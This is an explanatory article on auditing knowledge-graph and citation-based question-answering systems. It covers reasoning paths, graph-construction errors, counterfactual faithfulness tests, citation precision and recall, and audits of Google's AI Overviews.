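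The matching in step 1 probably deserves more suspicion than it gets. If the software wrongly picks the node for Best Supporting Actor, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is sound. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the question's entities have already been linked to the graph, so its accuracy figures leave out this kind of error.

### Three ways to use the graph

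The strictest design translates the question into a formal query, which the database then executes. The usual language for this is SPARQL. A simplified query for the Oscar question might look like this:

```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
  BestActorOscar  award.winner    ?actor .
  ?actor          work.with       ?director .
  ?director       nationality.of  America .
}
```

The terms with question marks are variables, and the database returns every director for whom all three lines hold. Under the third line, Christopher Nolan is on the list if the graph records American as one of his nationalities. The model only translates the question into this query, which an auditor can read. Because the query fully determines the answer, anyone with the same version of the graph can run it again and get the same names.

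However, formal queries break easily. Luo and colleagues note that the queries a model writes often fail to execute, which leaves the system without an answer. The system also has no answer when the graph lacks the information it needs. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is about Australia's majority party, but the graph has no majority party relation.

*Reasoning on Graphs* leaves more to the model. The model first writes a plan, a sequence of relations with no entities. The software then puts every path in the graph that fits the plan into the prompt, and the model answers from those paths. One test question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The search returned two paths that lead to the St. Louis Cardinals and then follow the same relation to a stadium, the first to Busch Stadium and the second to Roger Dean Stadium. The model answered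 Busch Stadium and gave the first path as its reason, but nothing in the paths favours either stadium. The model may have known from its training data that Roger Dean Stadium is the team's spring training ground.

On Complex WebQuestions, a set of questions that often need several hops, the answers at the ends of the retrieved paths had a precision of 18.9%. The model's selection raised precision to 57.7%. Recall, the share of the correct answers that the system returns, fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, so the model also discarded correct answers that the search had found.

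A path can also reach the right answer through relations that don't fit the question. Luo and colleagues train the planner on the shortest paths between the entities in a question and the known answers, whether or not the relations match the question's meaning. Their sample plan for "Who is the child of Alice" goes from Alice to her husband and then to his child. This plan would return a stepchild and miss a child Alice had with someone other than her husband.

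*PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise by putting only the highest-scoring paths in the prompt. But a neural network computes these scores from vectors, so they are about as hard to interpret as the embedding scores of passages. In the paper's example of a useful path, Amazon and Walmart both invest in retail. The path doesn't include the fact that the two companies compete, so the model has to infer it.

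An agent such as Think-on-Graph depends least on the recorded path. In the Australian example, the agent finds a triple that gives Anthony Albanese as prime minister, and the model supplies his party from memory. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent answers a question that a formal query could not. However, the recorded path lacks the last step, so an auditor can't use it to check the whole answer. If the agent reaches its maximum depth without enough evidence, the model answers from memory alone. Sun and colleagues examined the correct answers on three datasets and found that roughly 20% relied only on the model's own knowledge and another 7% combined it with the graph. These figures are for 2023 models and don't cover wrong answers.

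*Plan-on-Graph* (2024) keeps a fuller record. The agent splits the question into sub-objectives, updates a memory as it explores, and can go back to correct a bad path. *Exemplar-Guided Planing* (2025) uses the same kind of memory, which stores the triples explored so far, the paths that led to them and the current status of each sub-objective. For the Oscar question, the memory might show that the agent hadn't yet checked nationality. However, the model writes these status entries itself, and it may still use its own knowledge for the final answer. The record can also get long. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), Plan-on-Graph made nine times as many model calls as a more constrained agent on one set of four-hop questions.

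In *KnowPath* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes paths from memory before the search begins. These paths guide the choice of relations and entities, and they supply the answer if the graph doesn't yield one. Since a remembered path looks just like a retrieved one, the log has to label each path as remembered or retrieved. Other systems mix the designs. In BYOKG-RAG, as described in *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026), the model generates both paths and formal queries for tools to look up. An auditor of such a system needs to know whether a path or a query produced a given answer.

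### The Oscar question as two chains

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses the Oscar question as its main example. The agent builds a formal query from a main chain that finds candidates and a constraint chain that filters them.

The main chain starts at the Best Actor Oscar. At each step the database lists the relations that could extend the chain, and the model scores them and keeps three. The agent follows the best one and stores the others in case it has to backtrack. The model then checks whether the chain is correct and complete so far, and whether the entities at its end are the right type to answer the question. After `award.winner` the chain ends at actors, but the answer should be a director, so the agent continues. After `work.with` it ends at directors, but the agent hasn't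 yet dealt with the word "American". The agent therefore closes the main chain, and the database returns the candidates, including Steven Spielberg and Tom Hooper.

For the constraint chain, the model first restates what remains as "Among all directors, who is from America?" It also has to decide which entities the constraint applies to. If it chose the actors, the system would look for directors of any nationality who have worked with American winners, and the log would show the mistake. Here it chooses the directors, finds the relation `nationality.of` and selects America as the target. The software joins the two chains into a single query, much like the one above, and intersects the result with the candidates:

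final answers = candidates ∩ directors who satisfy the constraint

With the candidates Spielberg, Hooper, Demme and Mendes, the nationality constraint would leave Spielberg and Demme if the graph is correct. The joint query already contains the main chain, so it returns only candidates, and the intersection removes nothing more. Logging both lists is still useful because the difference between them shows which directors the constraint removed. Hooper should be among them because the graph gives his nationality as British. But an American director whose nationality is missing from the graph would be there too, so an auditor should check whether each rejected director has a nationality triple.

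The agent never lists the actors in between, because the query treats them as variables. To learn which winner connects Spielberg to the award, an auditor has to run the query again and ask for `?actor` as well.

Liu and colleagues also provide two fallbacks. If the constraint chain fails, the model filters the candidates from memory. If the main chain fails, the model answers without the graph. The system logs which fallback it used and why, and these entries feed into a score called the Knowledge-Grounded Rate. An auditor can also use them to see when a nationality came from memory. Constraints on dates and comparisons, such as "the oldest director", seem especially likely to be applied from memory, since a graph often has no relation that directly expresses them.

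### Dropped winners and remembered nationalities

Liu and colleagues contrast their method with beam search, which Think-on-Graph uses and which keeps only a few of the best partial paths at each step. In their illustration, the graph contains 97 Best Actor winners and the search keeps three. It discards the other 94, along with every director connected only to them. The model has little basis for this choice because it doesn't yet know whom any of the actors worked with. It may not even have their names, since the graph might identify Adrien Brody only as `m.0f4vbz`. The log would show three valid paths, but unless it also lists the discarded actors, an auditor can't tell whether a missing director never worked with a winner or worked only with winners the search dropped.

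*Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph* identifies the same weakness. A pruning prompt in *RJE* (2025) limits the model to ten entities, which would still lose 87 winners. One version of Think-on-Graph picks entities at random, on the assumption that entities of the same kind have similar relations. Random selection is reasonable for finding the next relation, but it doesn't help to complete a list of directors.

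*UniRel* (2025) prunes with a fixed rule, so an auditor can recompute the result. The rule removes entities with very many connections, unless they come from the question. The United States has very many connections, so if the software failed to link "American" to it, the rule could remove the node on which the answer depends. Sun and colleagues tried pruning with BM25, which would also give an auditor scores to recompute, but accuracy fell from 58.8% to 51.4% on Complex WebQuestions and from 76.2% to 58.7% on WebQSP, a simpler set.

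Compositional Chain-of-Relations doesn't choose among the actors, so all 97 stay in the search. It can still lose answers, because it keeps only three relations at each step. If the graph has separate relations for film and television work and the chain follows only the first, directors who worked with a winner only on television will be missing. On 500 questions with explicit constraints, its recall was 67.3%, compared with 51.9% for Plan-on-Graph and 48.6% for Think-on-Graph with the same language model. The method also handles constraints differently, so pruning alone doesn't explain the difference. Recall measures omissions better than the more common Hits@1, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Under Hits@1, a system that named only Spielberg would get the same score on the Oscar question as one that named every director.

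In their example of a constraint that a model judges from memory, the agent reaches Tom Hooper by a correct path, but the model then wrongly recalls that he is American. Every triple in the log is true, but the log omits the nationality judgment that put him on the list. An auditor can catch this by comparing the path with the question. If the question has a condition on nationality and no relation on the path concerns nationality, the condition must have been judged using something outside the path.

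### How text becomes a graph

When the database executes every step, the answer depends heavily on what the graph contains. Liu and colleagues ask their system which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The main chain finds eight teams, and the constraint chain leaves only the Washington Huskies football team, which is the benchmark's answer. But Robinson is best known for basketball, which he also played for the Huskies, and the university's teams share the song. If the basketball team was among the eight, it was probably excluded only because the graph didn't link it to the song.

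Some systems try to compensate for such gaps. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) adds relations to the model's list of options if other entities of the same type often have them. For example, the list could include nationality for a director whose nationality is missing from the graph. The log needs to mark these additions, or an auditor may take them for facts in the graph.

Liu and colleagues use Freebase and Wikidata, two large public graphs. Many other systems build a graph from their own documents. A language model reads each passage and writes triples, and the software merges names that seem to refer to the same entity. These steps happen before anyone asks a question, so the trace of a run usually omits them.

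The model can reverse a relation, misread it or invent a fact, and *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) found all three in a graph extracted from text. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a low error rate for its own system. Of 6,014 triples from 100 research tasks, 2.40% were faulty:

| Fault | Share of triples |
|---|---|
| Related to the evidence but not directly stated in it | 1.48% |
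| No basis in the evidence | 0.65% |
| Direction or meaning distorted | 0.27% |

One of the distorted triples claimed that the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media worsens legal barriers for transgender people, which reverses cause and effect. If faults occurred independently at this rate, about 7% of paths with three triples would contain at least one. The system's developers counted the faults themselves, and only in the triples that the model wrote. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) compares extracted graphs with a reference graph, so it can also count missing triples. An auditor without a reference graph would have to reread the documents to find them.

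Error rates also depend on what counts as a match. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) extracts people's club memberships and counts a triple as correct only if all three parts match the reference. But it treats two names of more than ten characters as a match if one contains the other. This works for clubs, whose names often come with extra details. With films, the same rule would accept *Philadelphia* in place of *The Philadelphia Story* as the film for which James Stewart won Best Actor.

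A triple can also be true without being in the source. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that a language model misread the relations defined in a medical vocabulary and used its own broader knowledge instead. The model's parametric knowledge can thus enter the graph during construction and later appear in a trace as a retrieved fact.

*LinearRAG* (2025) points out that models extract relations one passage at a time, without reconciling them across the collection. If one passage calls Sam Mendes American and another calls him British, the graph may contain both triples. A query for American directors would match only the first triple, so it would return Mendes with no sign of the conflict.

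Merging entities causes errors that are harder to see. *Less is More* (2025) shows that without merging, triples from different passages are not linked, and searching the graph is no better than ordinary retrieval. Any path from one passage to another therefore depends on a merge. Suppose one document describes Steve McQueen as an American actor, and another lists Steve McQueen as the director of *Widows*, in which he directed Robert Duvall, a Best Actor winner. The director is a different person, who is British. If the software merges the two, the graph contains a path from the Best Actor Oscar through Duvall to an American director, even though every triple on it comes from a true sentence.

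*Less is More* also has a language model rate the reliability of each triple, and deletes those with low scores. The model gets the triple without the source sentence, so it can judge how plausible a fact sounds but not whether the source supports it. As a result, the method may delete a surprising fact that the source states clearly.

Some systems add another layer of generated text. *EHRAG* (2026) describes Microsoft's GraphRAG, which extracts triples with a language model and groups closely connected entities into communities to answer questions about a whole collection. GraphRAG also has a model summarize each community and uses the summaries to answer these questions. An auditor who follows a citation to a summary finds text written by a model and still has to find the evidence behind it.

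### From a triple back to its sentence

The builder of a graph should store the link between a triple and its sentence when the model extracts the triple. Someone who searches for the sentence later may find a different one that happens to fit. The record should include:

- the document, its version, and the start and end positions of the sentence
- the model and prompt that extracted the triple, and the date
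- for a merged entity, the original mentions and the reason for the merge, so that someone can undo it
- for a summary, the triples and texts from which the model wrote it.

If several sentences yield the same triple, the record should keep every sentence, since one may turn out to be wrong. In the McQueen example, an auditor could follow the stored positions to two sentences about two different men. The auditor could not detect the error from the names alone, because they are identical.

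*LinearRAG* avoids much of this bookkeeping by making sentences and passages nodes of the graph and linking each entity to the text that mentions it, without extracting relations. An auditor can go straight from an entity to the text, but the graph shows only that two entities occur in the same sentence, not how they are related.

A nanopublication instead attaches a source to each individual claim. It is a small machine-readable record that stores the claim, its provenance and the details of its publication as separate, linked parts. One such record, in a registry run by Knowledge Pixels, is about the *Plan-on-Graph* paper, and its claim includes the paper's title and method.

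Even the right sentence may not be enough, because a triple often leaves out dates and conditions. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) advises users of its graphs to interpret the extracted facts in the context of the source papers. Sun and colleagues give an example of a triple that has the old name of the Philadelphia Phillies' spring training stadium, Bright House Field. The readable path made it easy to find the triple and change the name to Spectrum Field. But the stadium was renamed again in 2021, so the corrected triple needs a date too.

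## Whether the recorded graph path accounts for the answer

Even if an auditor finds a sound sentence behind every triple on a recorded path, the path may have had little to do with the answer. Developers of graph methods often present the path as the explanation. Liu and colleagues, who answered the Oscar question with two chains of relations, credit knowledge graphs with "transparent and controllable reasoning paths". A path explains an answer only if the model relied on the path and the answer depended on nothing outside it.

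Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, cast doubt on the first condition. They studied neural networks that use a knowledge graph and output which facts they weighted most. They altered the graphs with a trained policy, or even simple rules, until the graphs differed greatly from the originals in meaning and structure, yet the networks performed about as well as before. If a network does equally well with a scrambled fact, the high weight it gave that fact explains little about its answer.

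### Scoring answers by their origin

Liu and colleagues' Knowledge-Grounded Rate measures how far a system's answers come from the graph. Each answer gets a weight:

- 1 if it came entirely from running queries on the graph
- 0.5 if the graph supplied a partial result, such as a list of candidates, and the model finished from memory
- 0 if the model answered from memory alone.

The rate is the mean weight over all questions, given as a percentage. A second score, Faithful-F1, is the rate multiplied by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The results below used GPT-4.1-mini as the language model.

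| Method | Rate, WebQSP | Rate, Complex WebQuestions | F1, Complex WebQuestions | Faithful-F1, Complex WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 56.5 | 30.3 | 41.2 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 63.3 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 90.4 | 69.1 | 57.8 | 39.9 |

The rate measures something that accuracy does not. The same model without a graph reached an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP, but its rate was 0.

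Liu and colleagues developed Compositional Chain-of-Relations, designed the score and reran the rival systems themselves. They also chose the weight of 0.5, but on Complex WebQuestions their method would still come first with any weight from 0 to about 0.93, however each system's answers divide among the three labels. A single rate is harder to interpret. A rate of 69.1 could mean that 69.1% of the answers came entirely from the graph and the rest from memory, but it could also mean that 38.2% came entirely from the graph and the rest partly from it.

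The labels are a bigger concern than the weights. In Think-on-Graph, a model reads the paths and then writes the final answer. Its rate of 56.5 on WebQSP is possible only if at least 13% of its answers are labeled as coming entirely from the graph. But that label reflects the route the software took, and the model could have answered from memory even with a path in its prompt.

Faithful-F1 also multiplies two averages, so it can't show whether the correct answers are the ones that came from the graph. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, 50 from the graph and 50 from memory. The first gets all the graph questions right and all the memory questions wrong, and the second does the reverse. Both have a rate of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.5, which gives a Faithful-F1 of 0.25, even though only the first system's correct answers came from the graph. Multiplying weight by F1 for each question and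 then averaging would give 0.5 for the first system and 0 for the second.

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, avoid this problem by tracing the correct answers separately. They used graphs from which triples had been deleted at random, and asked 300 questions from Complex WebQuestions at the higher deletion level of 40%. One of the systems they tested, Generate-on-Graph, fills gaps in the graph with triples from the model's memory. It answered 118 questions correctly. Kang and colleagues reconstructed from the logs which of these answers the system could have reached:

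- 66.1% through the graph's own triples
- 3.4% only through an added triple that no passage supported
- 30.5% not at all, so the model must have supplied the answer itself.

On WebQSP the last share was 14.6%. These shares probably understate how often the model answers from memory, since an answer produced from memory can also lie at the end of a path. They come from a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) on a damaged graph, so they may not hold for a larger model or a complete graph.

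An auditor who accepted only the added triples supported by text would reject most of the true ones. Kang and colleagues searched all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in their collection for a passage that supported each correct addition, and found none for 76% to 96% of them, depending on the system and the dataset. The search required both names to appear in a single passage, so combining several passages might support some of the unsupported triples.

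### Entities that an agent visits and doesn't cite

A search agent that navigates a graph sees many more entities than it cites. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested whether the uncited entities affect the answer. They took 30 multi-hop questions from an existing benchmark and built a graph of 1,815 entities from the associated paragraphs. They tested three versions of the agent, all using the language model Mistral Small 4. The plain agent could cite anything. The software rejected the visited-only agent's citations to entities it had not visited. The evidence-first agent had to submit its evidence for validation before answering. On average, the agents visited between 10.5 and 11.9 entities and cited between 1.6 and 1.9.

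Those counts don't show that the citations are incomplete, because a tool that lists Tom Hanks's neighbours returns all of them, whether or not the agent needs them. Terrenzi and colleagues therefore changed the graph separately for each question, according to what the agent had visited and cited, and ran a fresh agent on it. They left out five questions that the model could answer without looking anything up. The table gives accuracy on the other 25.

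| Change to the graph | Plain | Evidence-first | Visited-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Remove the cited entities | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Remove as many uncited items at random | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Keep only the cited entities | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| Keep the structure, but only the text of cited entities | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Remove the visited but uncited entities | 68% | 68% | 60% |
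| Hide the text and metadata of those entities | 72% | 60% | 52% |

The plain agent's score fell from 76% to 36% without the entities it had cited, and was 84% after random removals, so the cited entities clearly mattered. But the questions ask for an entity, and the agent may well have cited the answer itself. Deleting Jonathan Demme from the graph would make it hard for an agent to name him, regardless of what led it to him the first time.

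The agents differed most when only the cited entities remained in the graph. The plain agent still answered 17 of the 25 questions correctly, compared with seven for the evidence-first agent and six for the visited-only agent. This is surprising, because the extra checks should make citations more reliable. Terrenzi and colleagues attribute the losses to missing context from the traversal, such as neighbours and relations. Another possible explanation is that the checks are hard to pass in a nearly empty graph.

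Restoring the structure raised the evidence-first agent's correct answers from seven to 15, although the agent still couldn't read the passages attached to uncited entities. Terrenzi and colleagues suggest that the position and connections of these entities guide the search. But a connection in a knowledge graph is also a fact, so an agent that can't open the passage about Demme can still read the triple (*Philadelphia*, directed by, Jonathan Demme). The graph started from the benchmark's own evidence triples, so some of what Terrenzi and colleagues call structure is probably ordinary evidence that the agent used but didn't cite.

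The evidence about visited but uncited entities is weaker. Each agent got two or three fewer questions right when they were removed, but this took away about nine entities per question. The random removals took away only about two, to match the number of cited entities. Without a random removal of nine entities, it's hard to say whether the drop came from which entities were removed or from how many.

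Chance could also explain a loss of that size. With 25 questions, each one counts for four percentage points, and an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Answers also vary between runs. After the random removals, 31% of the plain agent's answers changed even though its accuracy rose. The gap of 12 correct answers between removing cited entities and removing random ones is too large to attribute to chance, at least for this model and this small graph.

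In its comparison with simpler systems, the study lists passage retrieval's accuracy on all 30 questions (56.7%) beside the plain agent's accuracy on only the harder 25 (76%). Passage retrieval got 17 of the 30 right. Its accuracy on the harder 25 was between 48% and 68%, depending on how many of the five easy questions were among those 17. The agent's lead on the harder questions was therefore between 8 and 28 points.

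A more general difficulty is that a rerun agent can find another route. Suppose an agent reaches Demme through Hanks and cites Hanks. Without Hanks in the graph, it might reach Demme through Anthony Hopkins, who won Best Actor for *The Silence of the Lambs*, which Demme also directed. The answer would be the same even though the original run depended on Hanks. After losing its cited entities, the plain agent still gave six of its 19 original correct answers, and it may have reached some of them by another route. It also correctly answered three questions that it had originally got wrong. *MissDiag* (2026) warns that a lower score on an incomplete graph can combine the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to the gap, and the way the test is scored.

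An auditor can avoid detours by keeping the retrieved part of the graph fixed and rerunning only the step that writes the answer. *XGRAG* (2026) removes or alters one node or edge at a time, generates a new answer, and scores the component by how far the answer's meaning shifts. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) also removes whole sub-paths, and its graph stores metadata linking each component to its source. These tests show what the answering step used, but not whether an uncited entity helped the agent find the evidence.

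### Swapped and corrupted paths

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, also left the search out of the experiment. Each prompt contained 50 triples, including the answer path, the triples needed to get from the question to the answer. Canedo first kept the path and replaced all the other triples with ones about an unrelated entity. On 125 questions and four models, F1 stayed at about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

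If surrounding entities mainly help an agent find the evidence and matter little once it is in the prompt, this result does not contradict the finding that uncited context matters.

Canedo then replaced the whole set of triples with the set for a different question, this time with six models. When the prompt told the models to use only the provided facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. When it also allowed them to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Nearly all of the remaining score came from memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The log of such a run could show a correct answer next to 50 triples for a different question. GPT-5 scored 0.387 on the wrong triples, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027.

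The log should include the prompt's instruction on whether the model may use its memory, because that instruction affects the score. With no triples, the models scored 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts and 0.299 when free to use their memory. This difference skewed an early comparison by Canedo, which gave the strict instruction only to the models that had a graph and seemed to show that graphs harm answers to questions of three or four hops. Canedo retracts that finding. When models with and without a graph both received the strict instruction, the graph helped on questions of up to three hops, and the result for four hops was inconclusive.

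Triples beside the path can still reduce accuracy, however. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tested models on puzzles about family relations, with a prompt that contained only the facts needed for the answer. Adding two distracting facts attached to the path reduced accuracy by between 19% and 56% when the models were allowed to abstain. When they had to choose an answer, a single contradiction made by reversing an edge reduced accuracy by between 31.8% and 42.4%. Canedo's replacement triples came from an unrelated entity, so they were probably easier to ignore. For the Oscar question, a stray fact about another Steve McQueen seems more likely to cause a wrong answer than one about a university in Seoul.

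An answer can also depend only on the ends of a path. *HypoKG* (2026), a study of models that write biomedical hypotheses from graph paths, shuffled all but the first and last nodes of each path and scored how well the strength of each hypothesis matched the evidence. For the stronger models, such as Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet, the score fell by 0.68 to 1.11 points. For BioMistral-7B, the change in one of the shuffled conditions was 0.023 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An auditor reading a BioMistral log would see a chain of biological causes that the model had apparently ignored. The effect of shuffling also depends on the subject. In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026), shuffling the graph input hurt results on DBLP, a dataset about computer science publications, but not on the medical dataset PubMed.

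Attacks on the graph show that answers depend on it, but not completely. *RAG Safety* (2025) inserted a few false triples that completed a misleading chain of facts, which made four graph-based systems perform noticeably worse. According to Canedo, one attack of this kind reduced the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%. But retrieved false triples did not always affect the answer, because the model sometimes rejected them based on knowledge from its training.

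Some tests described as counterfactual leave the graph unchanged. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a basic graph system was overconfident. With GPT-3.5, it answered 17.7% of three-hop film questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 82 percentage points on average. To correct this, they have the model answer twice more from the same triples, telling it to assume that its answer was wrong, once because the retrieved context was poor and once because it used the context badly. The scoring rules assign all three prompts identical probabilities, so the final confidence reflects only how many of the three answers agree. The gap fell to 5.5 points, which is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. But a model that remembers an answer may well repeat it three times, so agreement is poor evidence that it used the path.

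The number of paths can mislead an auditor too. Three paths might support the claim that Sam Mendes is American, yet all come from one mistaken article. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of paths and the number of independent sources behind them while keeping the evidence the same. Extra paths shifted some models' judgements more than others', but every agent tested without further training spent a larger share of its steps on repeated walks when there were redundant supporting paths. Training the agents to pay attention to sources reduced this repetition, but it also reduced the number of distinct sources they reached and their accuracy on scientific claims. An auditor should therefore count the original documents behind a claim rather than the paths that lead to it.

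### What graph methods can guarantee

Some systems address these doubts by restricting what the model can write. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) blocks any continuation that would take a path outside the graph, so the path can't contain an invented entity or relation. The model then generates the answer without this constraint. The method therefore guarantees that the path exists in the graph, but not that the answer depends on it.

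In *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), accuracy falls steadily as the developers delete more of the paths that support answers. This is good evidence that the system depends on the graph overall, but it doesn't show which individual answers depend on it. The questions the system still answers correctly after the deletions may be the ones the model could answer from memory.

Kang and colleagues instead restrict what can enter the path. Their system adds a missing triple only if it finds a supporting passage, and it stores that passage's identifier. Otherwise, it leaves the gap. On the damaged version of Complex WebQuestions, it answered 38.3% of 300 questions correctly, against 39.3% for Generate-on-Graph, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The added triples had better sources, but the final answers were hardly easier to check. In a blind review of 120 cases, two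 people could verify 6.7% of the new system's answers and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's.

The path explains the most when the database itself produces the answer, as when Compositional Chain-of-Relations completes both chains for the Oscar question. If an auditor deleted the triple for Demme's nationality from a copy of the graph and reran the query, he would disappear from the list, and no model could add him back. The test requires no model calls, and no agent is involved that might take a different path on the rerun. It doesn't cover the model's choice of relations, which may already have excluded other directors.

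## Whether a citation supports the claim

A reader can check any answer that comes with sources by opening a cited page and comparing it with the claim. Deleting a triple and rerunning a query requires a copy of the graph, which most readers of a commercial system's answers don't have. The comparison shows whether the page supports the claim, but not whether the system used the page.

### Citation recall and citation precision

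Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose a system answers the Oscar question in four sentences and cites four pages, A to D.

| Sentence | Citations | What the pages contain | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Demme directed Tom Hanks in *Philadelphia*. | A, B | A credits both men. B, an interview about *Forrest Gump*, mentions neither Demme nor *Philadelphia*. | Yes |
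| Robert Zemeckis, an American, directed Hanks in *Forrest Gump*. | B, C | B names Zemeckis as the director. C gives his nationality. | Yes |
| Sam Mendes, an American, directed Kevin Spacey in *American Beauty*. | D | D names the film, director and star, but no nationality. | No |
| Steven Spielberg directed Daniel Day-Lewis in *Lincoln*. | None | | No |

Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 50%. The Spielberg sentence is true, but it counts against recall because it has no citation. Precision depends on whether partial support counts. Of the five citations, only the one from the Demme sentence to page A supports its whole sentence alone. Pages B and C each support part of the Zemeckis sentence and together support all of it. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, if those two citations count, and 1/5, or 20%, if each citation must support its whole sentence alone.

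Precision and recall are both needed. A system that kept only the citation to page A would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), where people judged the citations, Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% but a recall of 58.7%, so many of its statements lacked full support.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) computes similar scores from two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it.

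citation accuracy = pairs marked in both grids / pairs marked as citations

citation thoroughness = pairs marked in both grids / pairs marked as support

In their example, an answer has seven citations and ten supporting pairs, and four pairs appear in both grids. Its citation accuracy is 4/7 (57%), and its thoroughness is 4/10 (40%). Citation accuracy is precision under the strict rule, since it assesses each source separately.

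A third score, for unsupported statements, checks each statement against every source the answer lists, not just the ones the statement cites. A statement can therefore pass even if its own link leads to the wrong page. In the example, three of the seven citations are wrong, but only one of the six relevant statements counts as unsupported.

### Models as checkers

A person can check four sentences in a few minutes, but audits of popular products cover thousands of claims. Auditors therefore tend to have a model compare the claims with the cited pages and have people check a sample of the results.

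One option is an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a claim follows from a source text. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used one called HallOumi to audit Google's answers to health questions. Many cited pages were too long for it, so they cut each page into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if its probability was at least 0.5 for any single window, and a paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. These rules can reject supported claims and accept unsupported ones. The Zemeckis sentence would probably fail because no window contains both the film and his nationality. A paragraph with one supported sentence and one invented sentence would pass.

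Another option is a language-model judge, a general model that works from instructions and examples. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning for two steps. The model first split each answer into claims of one fact each and replaced pronouns with names. It then received the claims with the full text of the pages that the answer cited, and gave each claim one of five labels:

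- *Clear*, if a page states the claim directly.
- *Vague*, if the pages support it only in broader terms.
- *Ambiguous*, if the pages conflict, as when one dates the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another to 2024.
- *Incorrect*, if a page contradicts it. One answer had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- *Omitted*, if no cited page mentions it, as with a claim about where to buy tickets for the Coachella festival.

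The first two labels count as support. Splitting answers into claims introduces its own errors. Two people checked 100 answers and found that 24 of the model's 1,379 claims were faulty and that it had missed 273 facts, so about one fact in six never reached the judge.

People agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, 20 for each label. They confirmed all 60 sampled verdicts of *Ambiguous*, *Incorrect* and *Omitted*, so the judge seems reliable when it marks a claim as unsupported. But 85% of all verdicts are *Clear*, and a sample of 20 is too small to tell how many unsupported claims the judge marked as *Clear*.

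HallOumi did less well in the health audit. Its judgment matched a person's on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the person found support that the model had missed. Two people each judged a different set of statements, so the test didn't measure how often they would agree with each other.

Known error rates make it possible to correct the overall result. HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (a specificity of 90.9%). It found support for 47.1% of statements in the full audit. Some truly supported statements are missing from that figure and some unsupported ones are in it, and a standard formula adjusts for both:

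corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The corrected rate is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide mainly because the error rates come from only 100 statements. Venkit and colleagues also had people repeat 100 of their judge's checks before relying on it for about 80,000. They report a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate.

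### Audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results, usually with links to web pages. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, sent Google 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 returned an overview. Of the 98,020 claims that received a verdict, the cited pages supported 89.0%, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

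The university's press summary, WashU (2026), describes the 11% without support as an upper limit. The researchers couldn't collect social media posts, and some pages had changed before they were captured. If the posts supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cite social media, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

But other parts of the design make the rate too low. The judge compared each claim with all the collected pages that an overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. The facts lost in splitting might also have had less support than the rest. The failure rate could well be higher than 11% for someone who clicks the link beside a claim.

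Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, audited Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google was using its Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

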